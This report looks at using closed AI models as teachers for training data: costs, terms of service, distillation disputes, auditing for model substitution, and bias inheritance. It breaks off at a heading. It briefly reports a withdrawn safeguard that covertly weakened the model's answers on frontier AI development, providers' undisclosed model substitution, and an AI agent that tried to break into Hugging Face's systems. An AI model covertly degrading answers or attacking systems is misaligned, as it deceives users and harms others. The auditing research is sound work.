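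When a closed teacher doesn't return probabilities, a group using it to label data can't easily discard the doubtful labels. The teacher returns "positive" whether it gave that label a probability of 51% or 99%. If asked how confident it is, it generates an answer that may not match the underlying probability. The group can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but it pays for every repetition, and unknown settings may distort the count.

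Reasoning traces may also be missing or summarised. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, lists attempts to extract the model's "summarized thinking" among the requests that the service blocks. A summary may leave out the false starts and checks that led to an answer. A student trained on summaries would learn to write summaries of reasoning. Outsiders can't check how closely the teacher's summaries follow its original reasoning.

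### When another model answers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that could mix answers from two teachers in one dataset. Classifiers checked each request. If they flagged it as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Anthropic had the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead and told the user. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch, but at launch most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus, so a biology dataset collected then could consist mostly of Opus's answers.

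The switch was automatic in Anthropic's apps but not in its API, which most dataset builders would use. By default, the API blocked flagged requests and gave a reason, but customers could opt in to have a fallback model answer instead. A group using the default settings would therefore get a dataset with gaps, while a group that had opted in would get some answers from Opus.

Researchers could find it quite hard to tell which model wrote which parts of the second dataset. Bricken and colleagues explain that the classifiers could interrupt Fable partway through an answer while the service was streaming it. Opus then continued from what Fable had written, so a single training example could contain text from both models. Later turns in the same conversation could go straight to Opus with no marker in the answer. A usage record attached to each response did show which model had served it, and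 they warn customers not to rely on the name of the model they requested. A group that saved only the text has lost this information.

Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests, so the same prompt could get an answer from Opus at launch and from Fable afterwards. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also has less capable models answer some higher-risk requests and blocks others.

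The first version of Fable's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), described a safeguard that was meant to be invisible to users. If asked for help in developing the most advanced language models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal states. The newsletter Understanding AI reported an immediate outcry, including fears for academic research, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

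By 11 June Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. In the two days before then, a group that asked Fable for sample code for a pretraining pipeline could have collected deliberately weakened answers, each labelled with the correct model name. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this episode to argue that companies should guarantee how they will run a model for users, as well as publish the behaviour they train it to have.

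### Checking that a service delivers the model it names

Anthropic announced its switches, but a provider could also substitute a cheaper model without disclosing it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formally defines the problem of detecting such a substitution. The advertised model assigns a probability P(*y*|*x*) to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The auditor sees only answers and has to decide whether they came from that distribution or another, such as that of a smaller model in the same family.

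Researchers who buy access through resellers may not know which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 without the official price or regional restrictions. It identified 17 of them, which 187 academic papers had used. An audit of three found widespread differences from the official services and, for some endpoints (access points for particular models), evidence consistent with false claims about which model was answering. Three services are too few to show how common substitution is. The audit also used the official services as its standard, so its findings are not evidence against them.

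Someone with a copy of the advertised model can run a stricter test. API-TAIL starts from surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the model considers each token. (It is minus the logarithm of the token's probability.) The auditor adds up the surprisal of a whole response, subtracts the total that the model would be expected to produce, and divides by the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation:

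z = (observed surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If a response has a surprisal of 130, and the model's expected value is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, then z is 3. The auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch's scores are centred on zero, because legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together. A substitute model still produces some responses with unusual scores after this adjustment. The auditor counts the responses with a z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold, set by running the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

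*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised. The researchers then simulated cheating by replacing some answers with ones from other models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. One audit cost under 16 cents in API charges. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release on its developer's own platform, with ordinary user settings, the method caught none of the cases, and only 7% when a quarter of the answers were replaced. If a tenth of a dataset the size of Alpaca's came from a substitute like that, about 5,200 examples would be attributed to the wrong model, and the audit would probably miss the substitution.

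Results also depend on how much variation an auditor accepts as honest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that compares a service's response with responses from a local copy of the model, and reported that it was practical on three major public APIs. When API-TAIL's developers adapted that test and calibrated it to accept the same range of honest settings as API-TAIL, it detected none of the main substitutions at the 10% rate.

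Both tests need a local copy of the advertised model. They can help a group that rents an open-weight teacher from a host, as Sarkar did, but they can't confirm that OpenAI or Anthropic is running the model it names. An outsider can check a reseller of a closed teacher against the official service, but has no reference for checking the official service itself.

### Second-hand contamination

Secret training data also make it harder to measure what a student has learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model that trained on those questions may score well by remembering the answers, a problem known as contamination. Developers can search a student's training data for copies of the test, but a teacher can pass on the questions in a form that the search misses:

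1. The test questions get into the teacher's training data. They may come from a web page or, as Michaelov and colleagues note, from users who typed them into the service.
2. A group asks the teacher for new problems on the same subject. The teacher reproduces some of the test questions, perhaps with different names or wording.
3. The group removes exact copies of test questions from its dataset. The reworded ones remain.
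4. The student trains on these and does better on the original questions than its ability warrants.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a student model can solve half of them without having seen them. Its training data contain reworded versions of 100 of the questions, and it learns to answer all 100 correctly. It still solves half of the other 900, so its score is 100 + 450 = 550, or 55%. The extra five points look like ability transferred from the teacher, but on 1,000 new questions of equal difficulty, the student would still solve about 500. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how much of the test the teacher has memorized.

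Researchers cannot search a closed teacher's training data for test questions, as they could with a fully open teacher. The most practical check is to write new questions after the teacher's training has ended and give them to the student. If the student does much worse on these than on an older benchmark of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason. Giving both tests to the student's base model helps locate the source. If the base model shows the same gap, the leak probably happened in pretraining. If it does not, the teacher's data are the more likely source. Two tests are rarely of exactly equal difficulty, so a small gap is weak evidence of contamination.

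### Tracing a model back to synthetic data

An auditor may be able to detect that a model was trained on synthetic data even when its developers don't disclose their sources. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (USENIX Security 2025), using small models that classify or summarise text. They expected a classifier trained on synthetic text to be more confident than others when given similar text.

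Their simplest method needs only the classifier's outputs. The auditor trains ten reference classifiers on real data and ten on data that are partly or wholly synthetic, then sends 200 synthetic texts to the classifier under investigation. If its average confidence is above a threshold learned from the reference classifiers, the auditor concludes that it was trained on synthetic data. This was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar method for summarisers reached 88.0%. With access to a classifier's weights, the researchers could search for more revealing inputs, and accuracy rose to 94.4%. In one task they could also tell, with 94.5% accuracy, which of four language models had produced the data.

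These results come from balanced tests, in which half of the models had trained on synthetic data. If only one classifier in ten had, and the simplest method had the same error rate on both kinds of classifier, it would correctly flag about 87 out of 1,000 classifiers and wrongly flag about 119, so most of its flags would be wrong. Wu and colleagues also did not test large language models, because training enough of them for comparison would have cost too much. They expect the approach to carry over, but large models often have some synthetic text in their pretraining data, which would make it harder to find models without any for comparison. Even a correct result would not reveal the teacher's prompts, its settings or which examples it wrote.

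### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules could make some of this investigation unnecessary. Kapania and colleagues quote the November 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommended that developers document how they generate synthetic training data and name any models they used. The final code may differ, so the draft does not establish what developers must do now. Wu and colleagues cite a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training datasets, including the use of synthetic data.

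Naming the teacher would show whether a developer had used a closed model, and adding the exact version and dates of use would make the disclosure more useful. Lee goes further and argues that the law should encourage developers to disclose both the synthetic data and the process that generated them. Others could then check the data for leaked test questions and missing topics. But a student's developer can disclose only what it knows. A group that used Fable 5 could name the model and publish every prompt and response, and still be unable to report which models had helped to train Fable.

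## What does a closed teacher cost, and what do its terms allow?

Providers of closed models sell tokens at two prices, a lower one for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model returns). A group can estimate the cost of a dataset from these prices and a few other quantities:

cost = R × N × k × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) / (1 − f)

N is the number of examples, and k is the number of answers the group requests for each. The average request uses t_in input tokens and t_out output tokens, at prices of p_in and p_out per token. The group pays for but cannot use a share f of the requests, for example because the answer breaks off halfway. R is the number of times the group generates the whole dataset.

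OpenThoughts 3, with 1.2 million examples and about 10 billion tokens, is a useful size to work with, although its makers used an open-weight teacher. Each example averages about 8,300 tokens. Suppose a closed teacher costs $10 per million output tokens, and that the group requests one answer per example and every answer is usable. One pass then costs:

1,200,000 × 8,333 × $0.00001 ≈ $100,000

Input adds little to the cost here. If the average prompt is 200 tokens long and input costs $2 per million tokens, all the prompts cost $480. For labelling, input is nearly all of the cost. A group that sends the same model 1.2 million documents of 8,000 tokens each, and gets back a five-token label for each, pays $19,200 for input and $60 for output.

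### Prices in late 2026

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at the same prices as Astra. Groups can also rent open-weight models by the token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens during peak hours and half that at other times. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a comparison by a billing company, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10. Moonshot's older Kimi K3 costs $15 from Doubleword, an independent host.

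Dataset builders can usually wait for their answers, so they can often pay less. OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists a batch rate of 60% of the standard price. The table applies these prices to one pass of the dataset above, including 200 input tokens per prompt.

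| Teacher | Access | Price per million output tokens | One pass, standard price | One pass, batch or off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40 | $402,000 | $201,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $40 | $402,000 | $201,000 |
| Kimi K3, from Doubleword | Open-weight | $15 | $151,000 | $75,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $10 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $10 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
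| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | $3.96 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same list price as GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna costs 25 cents per million output tokens at a discounted rate called Flex, or about $2,500 for the whole dataset. As Solvimon points out, running an open-weight model takes as much computing power as running a closed one of similar size, so releasing the weights removes the developer's profit margin but not the cost of running the model. It also lets other companies sell the same model, sometimes for less. Doubleword charges $7.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 in 24-hour batches, while Moonshot charges $15, or $9 with its own batch discount.

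List prices alone also don't determine which teacher is cheaper for a given set of problems. According to Solvimon, recent Claude models divide the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than their predecessors did. If the 10 billion tokens were counted with the older tokenizer, the cost of a Fable pass would rise to about $520,000. Kimi K3 used so many tokens at its launch that comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more than on GPT-5.6, despite similar list prices. A group that pays for longer reasoning traces may or may not get better training data.

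The group may not get reasoning traces from a closed teacher. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning them, which pushed developers who want reasoning data towards open models. The $402,000 for a pass with Astra or Fable would then buy final answers and perhaps summaries. The group would also be paying for the withheld reasoning if the provider charges for it.

Prices also change quickly, and they usually fall. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, three weeks after launch. A group that bought 10 billion output tokens in those three weeks would have paid about $60,000, compared with $12,000 after the cut. Axios named cheaper Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Prices can also rise when an introductory offer ends. Google launched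 Gemini 4 Carbon at $10 per million output tokens and scheduled an increase to $20 for 1 December 2026. OpenAI's agreement allows a new price to take effect 14 days after it is posted, and under Anthropic's the wait is at most 30 days, so a grant budget written in spring can easily be out of date by autumn.

### Why one pass is never enough

The table prices a single clean pass, but few projects need only one. Groups try out prompts, request several answers so that they can keep the best, and repeat the procedure to see how much the results vary. At $10 per million output tokens, and ignoring input, a fairly modest plan for the same dataset could look like this:

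| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Try four prompts, each on 1% of the examples | $4,000 |
| Generate four answers to every example and keep the best | $400,000 |
| Repeat the full procedure five times at a tenth of the size | $200,000 |
| Replace the 5% of answers that fail | $32,000 |
| Total | $636,000 |

The plan costs more than six times as much as the single pass. It would cost about $2.5 million with a teacher priced at $40 per million output tokens, and $126,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro outside peak hours.

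An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. A group can test a different filter on answers it has already saved, paying only to train another student, but it has to generate new answers to test a different prompt or teacher. A small group is likely to drop large ablations that need new answers first, and without them it can't tell which of its choices made the dataset work.

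Outside groups that try to replicate the work pay only for computing time if they retrain on the released data, but regenerating the data costs at least as much as generating it the first time.

The bill can grow much larger when a closed model scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand discuss whether Chinese developers could be using Fable or GPT-5.6 for this. Lambert recalls that the American developer Thinking Machines reported roughly 20 to 40 million attempts in its final reinforcement learning run. In the web-page project that used GPT-5.6 Terra as judge, each judgement cost around 16 cents. At that price, judging 20 to 40 million attempts would cost $3.2 million to $6.4 million for each run. These figures are on the high side, because judging an interactive web page takes more tokens than judging most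 things. Lambert adds that the strongest closed models are slow enough to delay training, and might not be better judges than a smaller model built for the purpose.

### Running the teacher on one's own hardware

A group with the weights can stop paying per token and pay for machines instead. The cost then depends on how fast the machine produces text:

cost = (output tokens / tokens per second) × price of the machine per second

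Stanford reported fine-tuning Alpaca for under $100 in three hours on eight A100 processors, so such a machine cost at most about $33 an hour in 2023. At an assumed $32 an hour and 10,000 tokens per second across all simultaneous requests, the machine would need 278 hours to produce 10 billion tokens, at a cost of about $8,900. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same job would take 116 days and cost $89,000. To match DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4 Pro, the machine would have to average about 4,500 tokens per second, including idle time.

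The speeds are invented, and real ones vary widely with the size of the model. Small teachers are easy to run quickly, but the largest open-weight models are not. Brand says that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), needs a whole server of NVIDIA's B300 processors just to load. A group that wants such a teacher for a single dataset will usually do better to rent it by the token, and can still download the weights in case somebody needs to regenerate the data later.

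Universities often have computing time but little cash, which changes the comparison. Lambert's February 2026 Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes how the Olmo 3 team, which included Lambert, made its synthetic data with donated cloud credits and millions of processor hours on the Frontier supercomputer. The team did not own that many processors and could not have afforded them. Lambert regards a closed model's API as another way to get computing power. A cluster requires a large commitment in advance, while an API customer pays only for what it uses.

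### What the terms forbid

All three of the big American providers forbid customers to use their services to build competitors, in slightly different words.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bars customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with two exceptions. The first allows customers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, but this is of little use now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. The second allows them to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that these are "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". A laboratory can therefore label documents with GPT-6.2 Sol, train a classifier on the labels and use it privately, whether or not it competes with OpenAI. The exception no longer applies if the laboratory publishes the classifier.

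Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from accessing its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so. An April 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibits customers from using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services", which include the Gemini API.

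Much depends on what counts as competing, which OpenAI's agreement does not define, although it defines dozens of other expressions. A general-purpose assistant sold to the public plainly competes with ChatGPT. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by a university to study how students learn from teachers probably does not, at least commercially, but somebody could download it and use it instead of paying OpenAI. Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's exempts academic or non-commercial research.

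People who use a chat product may be under stricter terms than API customers. OpenAI's education terms repeat the ban on competing models and also forbid users from extracting output automatically, which rules out most dataset building for any purpose.

Researchers have trained models on the outputs of closed models despite the risk of breaching providers' terms. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that academics and open-model developers worried a great deal about these terms in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded during 2024, and by February 2026 no provider had taken action against a smaller model builder. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't amount to permission, and providers can still decide to enforce their terms.

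Some groups avoid a closed teacher's costs and terms by using no teacher. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, entirely on public datasets. They wanted control over every step, so they pretrained the model themselves and used no synthetic data from any outside model, closed or open-weight. Most of their experiments needed only a few graphics processors. However, a reranker's task is narrow, and the project deliberately excludes coding and general reasoning, the areas where developers now rely most heavily on synthetic data.

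Open-weight teachers also come with licence terms. Brand mentions that the Chinese company Tencent used to exclude anyone in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea from using its models, and only recently released one under the permissive Apache licence. A researcher has to check the licence for the model version that generated the data.

### Breach of contract and copyright infringement

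Breaking a provider's terms is different from infringing copyright, although people often describe both as stealing. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, while a copyright owner can also enforce their rights against people who have no agreement with them, because copyright is a right in the work itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign all their rights in a model's output, "if any", to the customer. They may have none to assign, because copyright in the United States requires a human author, and text that a model wrote on its own may belong to nobody. Anthropic's assignment depends on the customer's keeping to the terms, so Anthropic could argue that a customer who trained a competing model never received the rights, but it would still have to show that it had any.

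A provider therefore has a much clearer claim for breach of contract. It can suspend or close the customer's account and seek damages or a court order to stop the breach. Both companies generally limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, although OpenAI's limit does not cover wilful misconduct. A university group that spent $5,000 on a dataset could worry more about losing access than about damages.

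It is less certain how the terms apply once the group releases its dataset. Someone who downloads it has made no promise to the provider about that text, and may not know which model wrote it. Even if that person is an OpenAI customer, on a plain reading the ban does not cover answers that OpenAI's model gave to somebody else, because OpenAI's agreement defines output as the response to the customer's own input. The group that made the dataset is in a weaker position, especially under Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic could argue that publishing the data supported other people's attempts to train competing models. An arbitrator would have to decide what counts as "support".

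A group that puts an open licence on its dataset can license only the rights it owns, and it remains bound by its promise to the provider, whatever the licence allows others to do. A careful release would state which model generated each part of the data and which version of the terms applied at the time, so that users can judge for themselves. Stanford did something similar when it restricted Alpaca to non-commercial use.

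Copyright can also cause trouble because a teacher may reproduce passages from a book or article in its training data, and the owner of that text could sue anyone who copies a dataset containing them. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against such claims, but only if they obtained the output through authorised use. A group that broke the rule on competing models might also lose this protection.

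### The dispute over Chinese developers

For several years, providers objected to distillation mostly in their terms of service. Their objections became more public when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and OpenAI accused the company of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.

In February 2026 Anthropic made a broader accusation, which Lambert quotes in Interconnects. It named three Chinese developers and said they had run "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms and its regional restrictions.

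| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What they were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against criteria, and rewriting politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, but DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was tiny, about three times the number of examples in Alpaca. Lambert thought its effect on DeepSeek's next model would be negligible. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The set used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 had 20 billion. At $10 per million tokens, the collected text would cost $1.5 million to $4 million, which is not a large sum for companies of their kind. The exchange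 counts come from Anthropic alone, and they measure how much the developers used Claude, not how much they gained from it.

The Next Web reported on 8 September that three US national security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anthropic had earlier made a similar accusation against fewer companies.

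In November, Reuters published a longer account, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It reported that in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of these people is neutral, and the disagreement is over how much a student can gain from a teacher's text, which the accusations do not measure.

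Distillation was still not illegal in itself when Reuters published its report. By mid-2026, Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China (separate from Interconnects), had described proposals in Washington for laws against it. For now, then, American companies rely mainly on their contracts, which are hard to enforce against developers in China.

### The case for restrictions and the case against

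The providers' first argument is that competitors who distil a model benefit from investment they did not make. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a "widely used and legitimate training method", and that developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects that a competitor can use the method to gain another company's capabilities far faster and more cheaply than by building them from scratch. A passage quoted on Hacker News, apparently from an Anthropic support article, describes such customers as "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". The API price covers running the model and a margin, but a customer who pays $402,000 for 10 billion tokens from Fable has contributed very little to the cost of creating it. If enough competitors did this, companies would have less reason to spend money on the next model or to sell access to it.

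Security is the other concern. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2 capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could use it to cause serious harm, so it blocks or redirects many requests on these subjects. Those safeguards are part of the service, so a student trained on Fable's answers does not come with them, and if its developer releases the weights, nobody can add them afterwards. The safeguards also keep the most dangerous answers out of the student's training data, which weakens this concern. But a student that learns from Fable to write and test software could still become better at finding security flaws.

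Lambert argues that the debate confuses abuse of access with an ordinary training method. A provider has a legitimate complaint if a developer opens accounts under false names or buys access from a country where the provider does not operate, whatever the developer does with the model's output. Nearly everyone in the field trains on model output. Lambert points out that any synthetic data from a model one does not own is arguably distillation, and that most of this is harmless work such as cleaning up existing documents. A law against distillation as such would therefore catch university groups and small companies along with the developers that Anthropic named.

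This distinction seems right, and Anthropic partly concedes it in its statement, but it does not fully address the complaint about investment. A company that opened an account under its real name, paid the full price and used the output to train a rival model would not have abused its access, yet Anthropic would object just as strongly.

Others doubt that restrictions would achieve much. Interconnected accepts that Anthropic may choose its customers, but argues that the three developers turned to distillation mainly because they lacked good data and had no large parent company to supply it. It says a Chinese data industry could fill that gap fairly soon, so cutting them off would be only a temporary setback. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely while companies sell access to their best models, and expects export controls on processors to have far more effect.

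In July 2026, the technology writer Ben Thompson argued that the government should make it unlawful for providers' terms to forbid distillation. Lambert was sympathetic to that conclusion but rejected one of Thompson's reasons for it, that distillation becomes more useful as developers do more reinforcement learning. If the proposal became law, the uncertainty over academic datasets would largely disappear. But providers would lose their main legal protection and might respond by selling less.

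### Countermeasures and their side effects

Without waiting for legislation, providers have adopted measures against distillation, all of which also affect people who have done nothing wrong. They hide or summarise reasoning traces, check who their customers are, restrict the countries in which they operate, and use classifiers to flag requests that resemble distillation.

Hidden reasoning traces probably harm research the most. Google once showed users Gemini's reasoning, and some prominent early work on reasoning models used those traces as training data. Google then hid them, and Lambert suspects it did so for fear of distillation. Nobody can repeat or extend that work with current Gemini models. Researchers who study whether a model's reasoning affects its answers have lost the same evidence, even though their work has nothing to do with building a competitor.

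Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use its services. Identity checks are easier for an established university than for an independent researcher or a student in an unsupported country. Anthropic also keeps what customers send to Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Some eligible customers can avoid this retention, but for the rest it may rule out using Fable to label medical records or other confidential text.

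Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 flagged suspected distillation, alongside cybersecurity and biology. Classifiers can mistakenly flag dataset builders, who send many similar prompts, often through an automated program, and may ask the model to show its working. Scientists whose work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, but Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists none for people who study model training.

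Blocking legitimate users of American closed models by mistake can send them to the Chinese developers that the restrictions are meant to hold back. This happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, although the safeguards involved were for cybersecurity, not against distillation. According to Brand, somebody's AI agent tried to break into the company's systems in July 2026. Safeguards stopped staff from analysing the attack with GPT and Claude, so they used GLM, a less capable Chinese open-weight model.

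### The June 2026 suspension

Customers can also lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In June 2026, within weeks of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it and the related Mythos 5 after a US government directive, and people who had built their work around the models lost access overnight. Anthropic apologised and later restored access.

Providers normally give months of notice before retiring a model, but they can suspend access without any. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service immediately if the law prohibits providing it. The company promises reasonable efforts to notify customers but accepts no liability for their losses, including lost data. OpenAI reserves a similar right and lists governmental action among the events for which neither side is responsible, so in both cases customers bear all the losses from an interruption.

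Suppose a group had collected half of its planned 1.2 million examples from Fable 5 when the suspension began. It could have waited without knowing for how long, published a smaller dataset, or finished with another teacher and accepted a dataset from two models. A group using Fable as a judge during reinforcement learning would have had to stop training, because another judge would have scored the student's attempts by a different standard.

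Weights on a researcher's own disk would have kept working, because a provider cannot switch them off. Governments could still restrict their use, though. Lambert and Brand describe discussions in Washington in July 2026 about restricting American companies' use of the best Chinese open-weight models. If such restrictions took effect, some American groups could lose the legal use of a teacher even though they still had the file.

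A group can limit the damage from an interruption at almost no cost by sending its prompts in random order. If it works through them by subject and loses access halfway, it may have all of the mathematics and none of the chemistry. With random order, the half it has collected is a fair sample of the dataset it had planned. The group can also send a few thousand of the same prompts to a second teacher at the start, to find out how different the answers would be before it needs to switch. At $10 per million output tokens, this costs less than $1,000.

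## Which of the teacher's visible biases reach the student?

Even when a teacher is closed, anyone who has the dataset can read what it wrote. A reader might notice that most of its engineers are men, that it avoids certain political questions, or that it opens every answer by flattering the user. Some of these habits reach the student and others don't. (Students can also acquire traits that leave no visible sign in the text, an effect known as subliminal learning.)

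Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token that the teacher wrote, given the text before it. If the teacher calls 80% of its engineers "he", a student that fits the dataset perfectly will also give "he" a probability of 80%.

A dataset can exaggerate a teacher's habits before any student trains on it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, generated their data at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely still. The software raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If "he" has a probability of 80% and "she" has the other 20%, "he" will appear about 88% of the time:

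0.8^(1/0.7) / (0.8^(1/0.7) + 0.2^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.88

At temperature zero every engineer would be "he", and the student would never see the alternative.

This arithmetic applies only to prompts like those in the training data. A student also has tendencies from its own pretraining, so experiments are needed to show how it behaves on other prompts.

### Social stereotypes and cultural defaults

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experiment on stereotypes. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate examples, mixed these with real data and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% was synthetic. Most of the prompts asked for one of six kinds of bias, but one neutral set contained no cues about gender.

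The training set for gender had 3,600 biographies of people in six professions. The researchers then asked the student to identify professions from new biographies, half about men and half about women. Accuracy rose for men and fell for women, whatever the share or kind of synthetic data. The student also recommended higher salaries than before for both sexes, but the increase was larger for men, so the gap widened under every kind of bias except one.

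The ratio of men to women in the synthetic data was a poor predictor of these results. With neutral prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in software engineering and every other profession except architecture, yet the neutral set led to the largest disparities in hiring recommendations.

Repeated training made the bias worse. In each round, the researchers mixed fresh real biographies with an equal number of synthetic ones. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women from round to round, and the student eventually became less accurate for everyone.

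A larger test with GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. The researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased synthetic ones, and the fine-tuned model recommended hiring more women, with higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. They suspect that OpenAI's earlier training for fairness had made the model sensitive to gender, and that the biased text strengthened that tendency. If so, the effect of biased text depends heavily on which student model is trained on it.

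Results for culture were mixed too. Llama's answers to questions about values differed from people's answers more for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. After training on its own text, it got worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia, but it got better at detecting hate speech when the synthetic share was 10% or 20%. At shares of 20% and 50%, its stories contained more negative adjectives for Arabic culture and fewer for Spanish culture.

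These experiments trained models on their own output and left data from other models to future work, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when a group trains Llama on GPT's answers. Choosing a teacher whose developers have reduced its biases may not keep those biases out of the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of removing bias from neural models and found that distillation did not reliably preserve the benefit. In many cases the student relied more on misleading cues than its teacher did. Transfer worked best when the two models were of similar size, but a closed teacher is usually much larger than its student.

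### A weakness that did not grow

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that synthetic data mostly didn't strengthen a known weakness, though they had expected it to. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take the shortcut of answering yes if every word of the second sentence appears in the first, which fails on pairs such as "The lawyer who saw the judge left" and "The judge left".

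The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to generate sentence pairs and others to classify them. The classifiers trained first on between zero and about 392,000 human-written pairs, then on up to 73,080 synthetic ones. The researchers tested them on ordinary pairs and on the HANS set, which contains pairs designed to defeat the shortcut.

If synthetic data strengthened the shortcut, ordinary scores should have risen while HANS scores fell. This pattern was clear only for the classifier that started with 20,000 human-written pairs. The one that started with all 392,000 also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. In most settings, adding human-written data improved HANS accuracy more, or reduced it less, than adding synthetic data.

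The datasets help explain why the effect was small. Pairs with complete word overlap were more than twice as common in the synthetic data, but the shortcut of answering "yes" to them was only slightly more reliable there. Zhang and Pavlick found that "yes" was correct for about 90% of these pairs in the human-written data and about 92% in the synthetic data. When they built a synthetic set in which "yes" was always correct for such pairs, accuracy on the HANS pairs that defeat the shortcut fell towards zero. Biased text could therefore damage the model, but this generator's ordinary output wasn't biased enough to do so. The study covers one weakness in one fairly old model, and other biases may well behave differently.

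### Refusals and political slant

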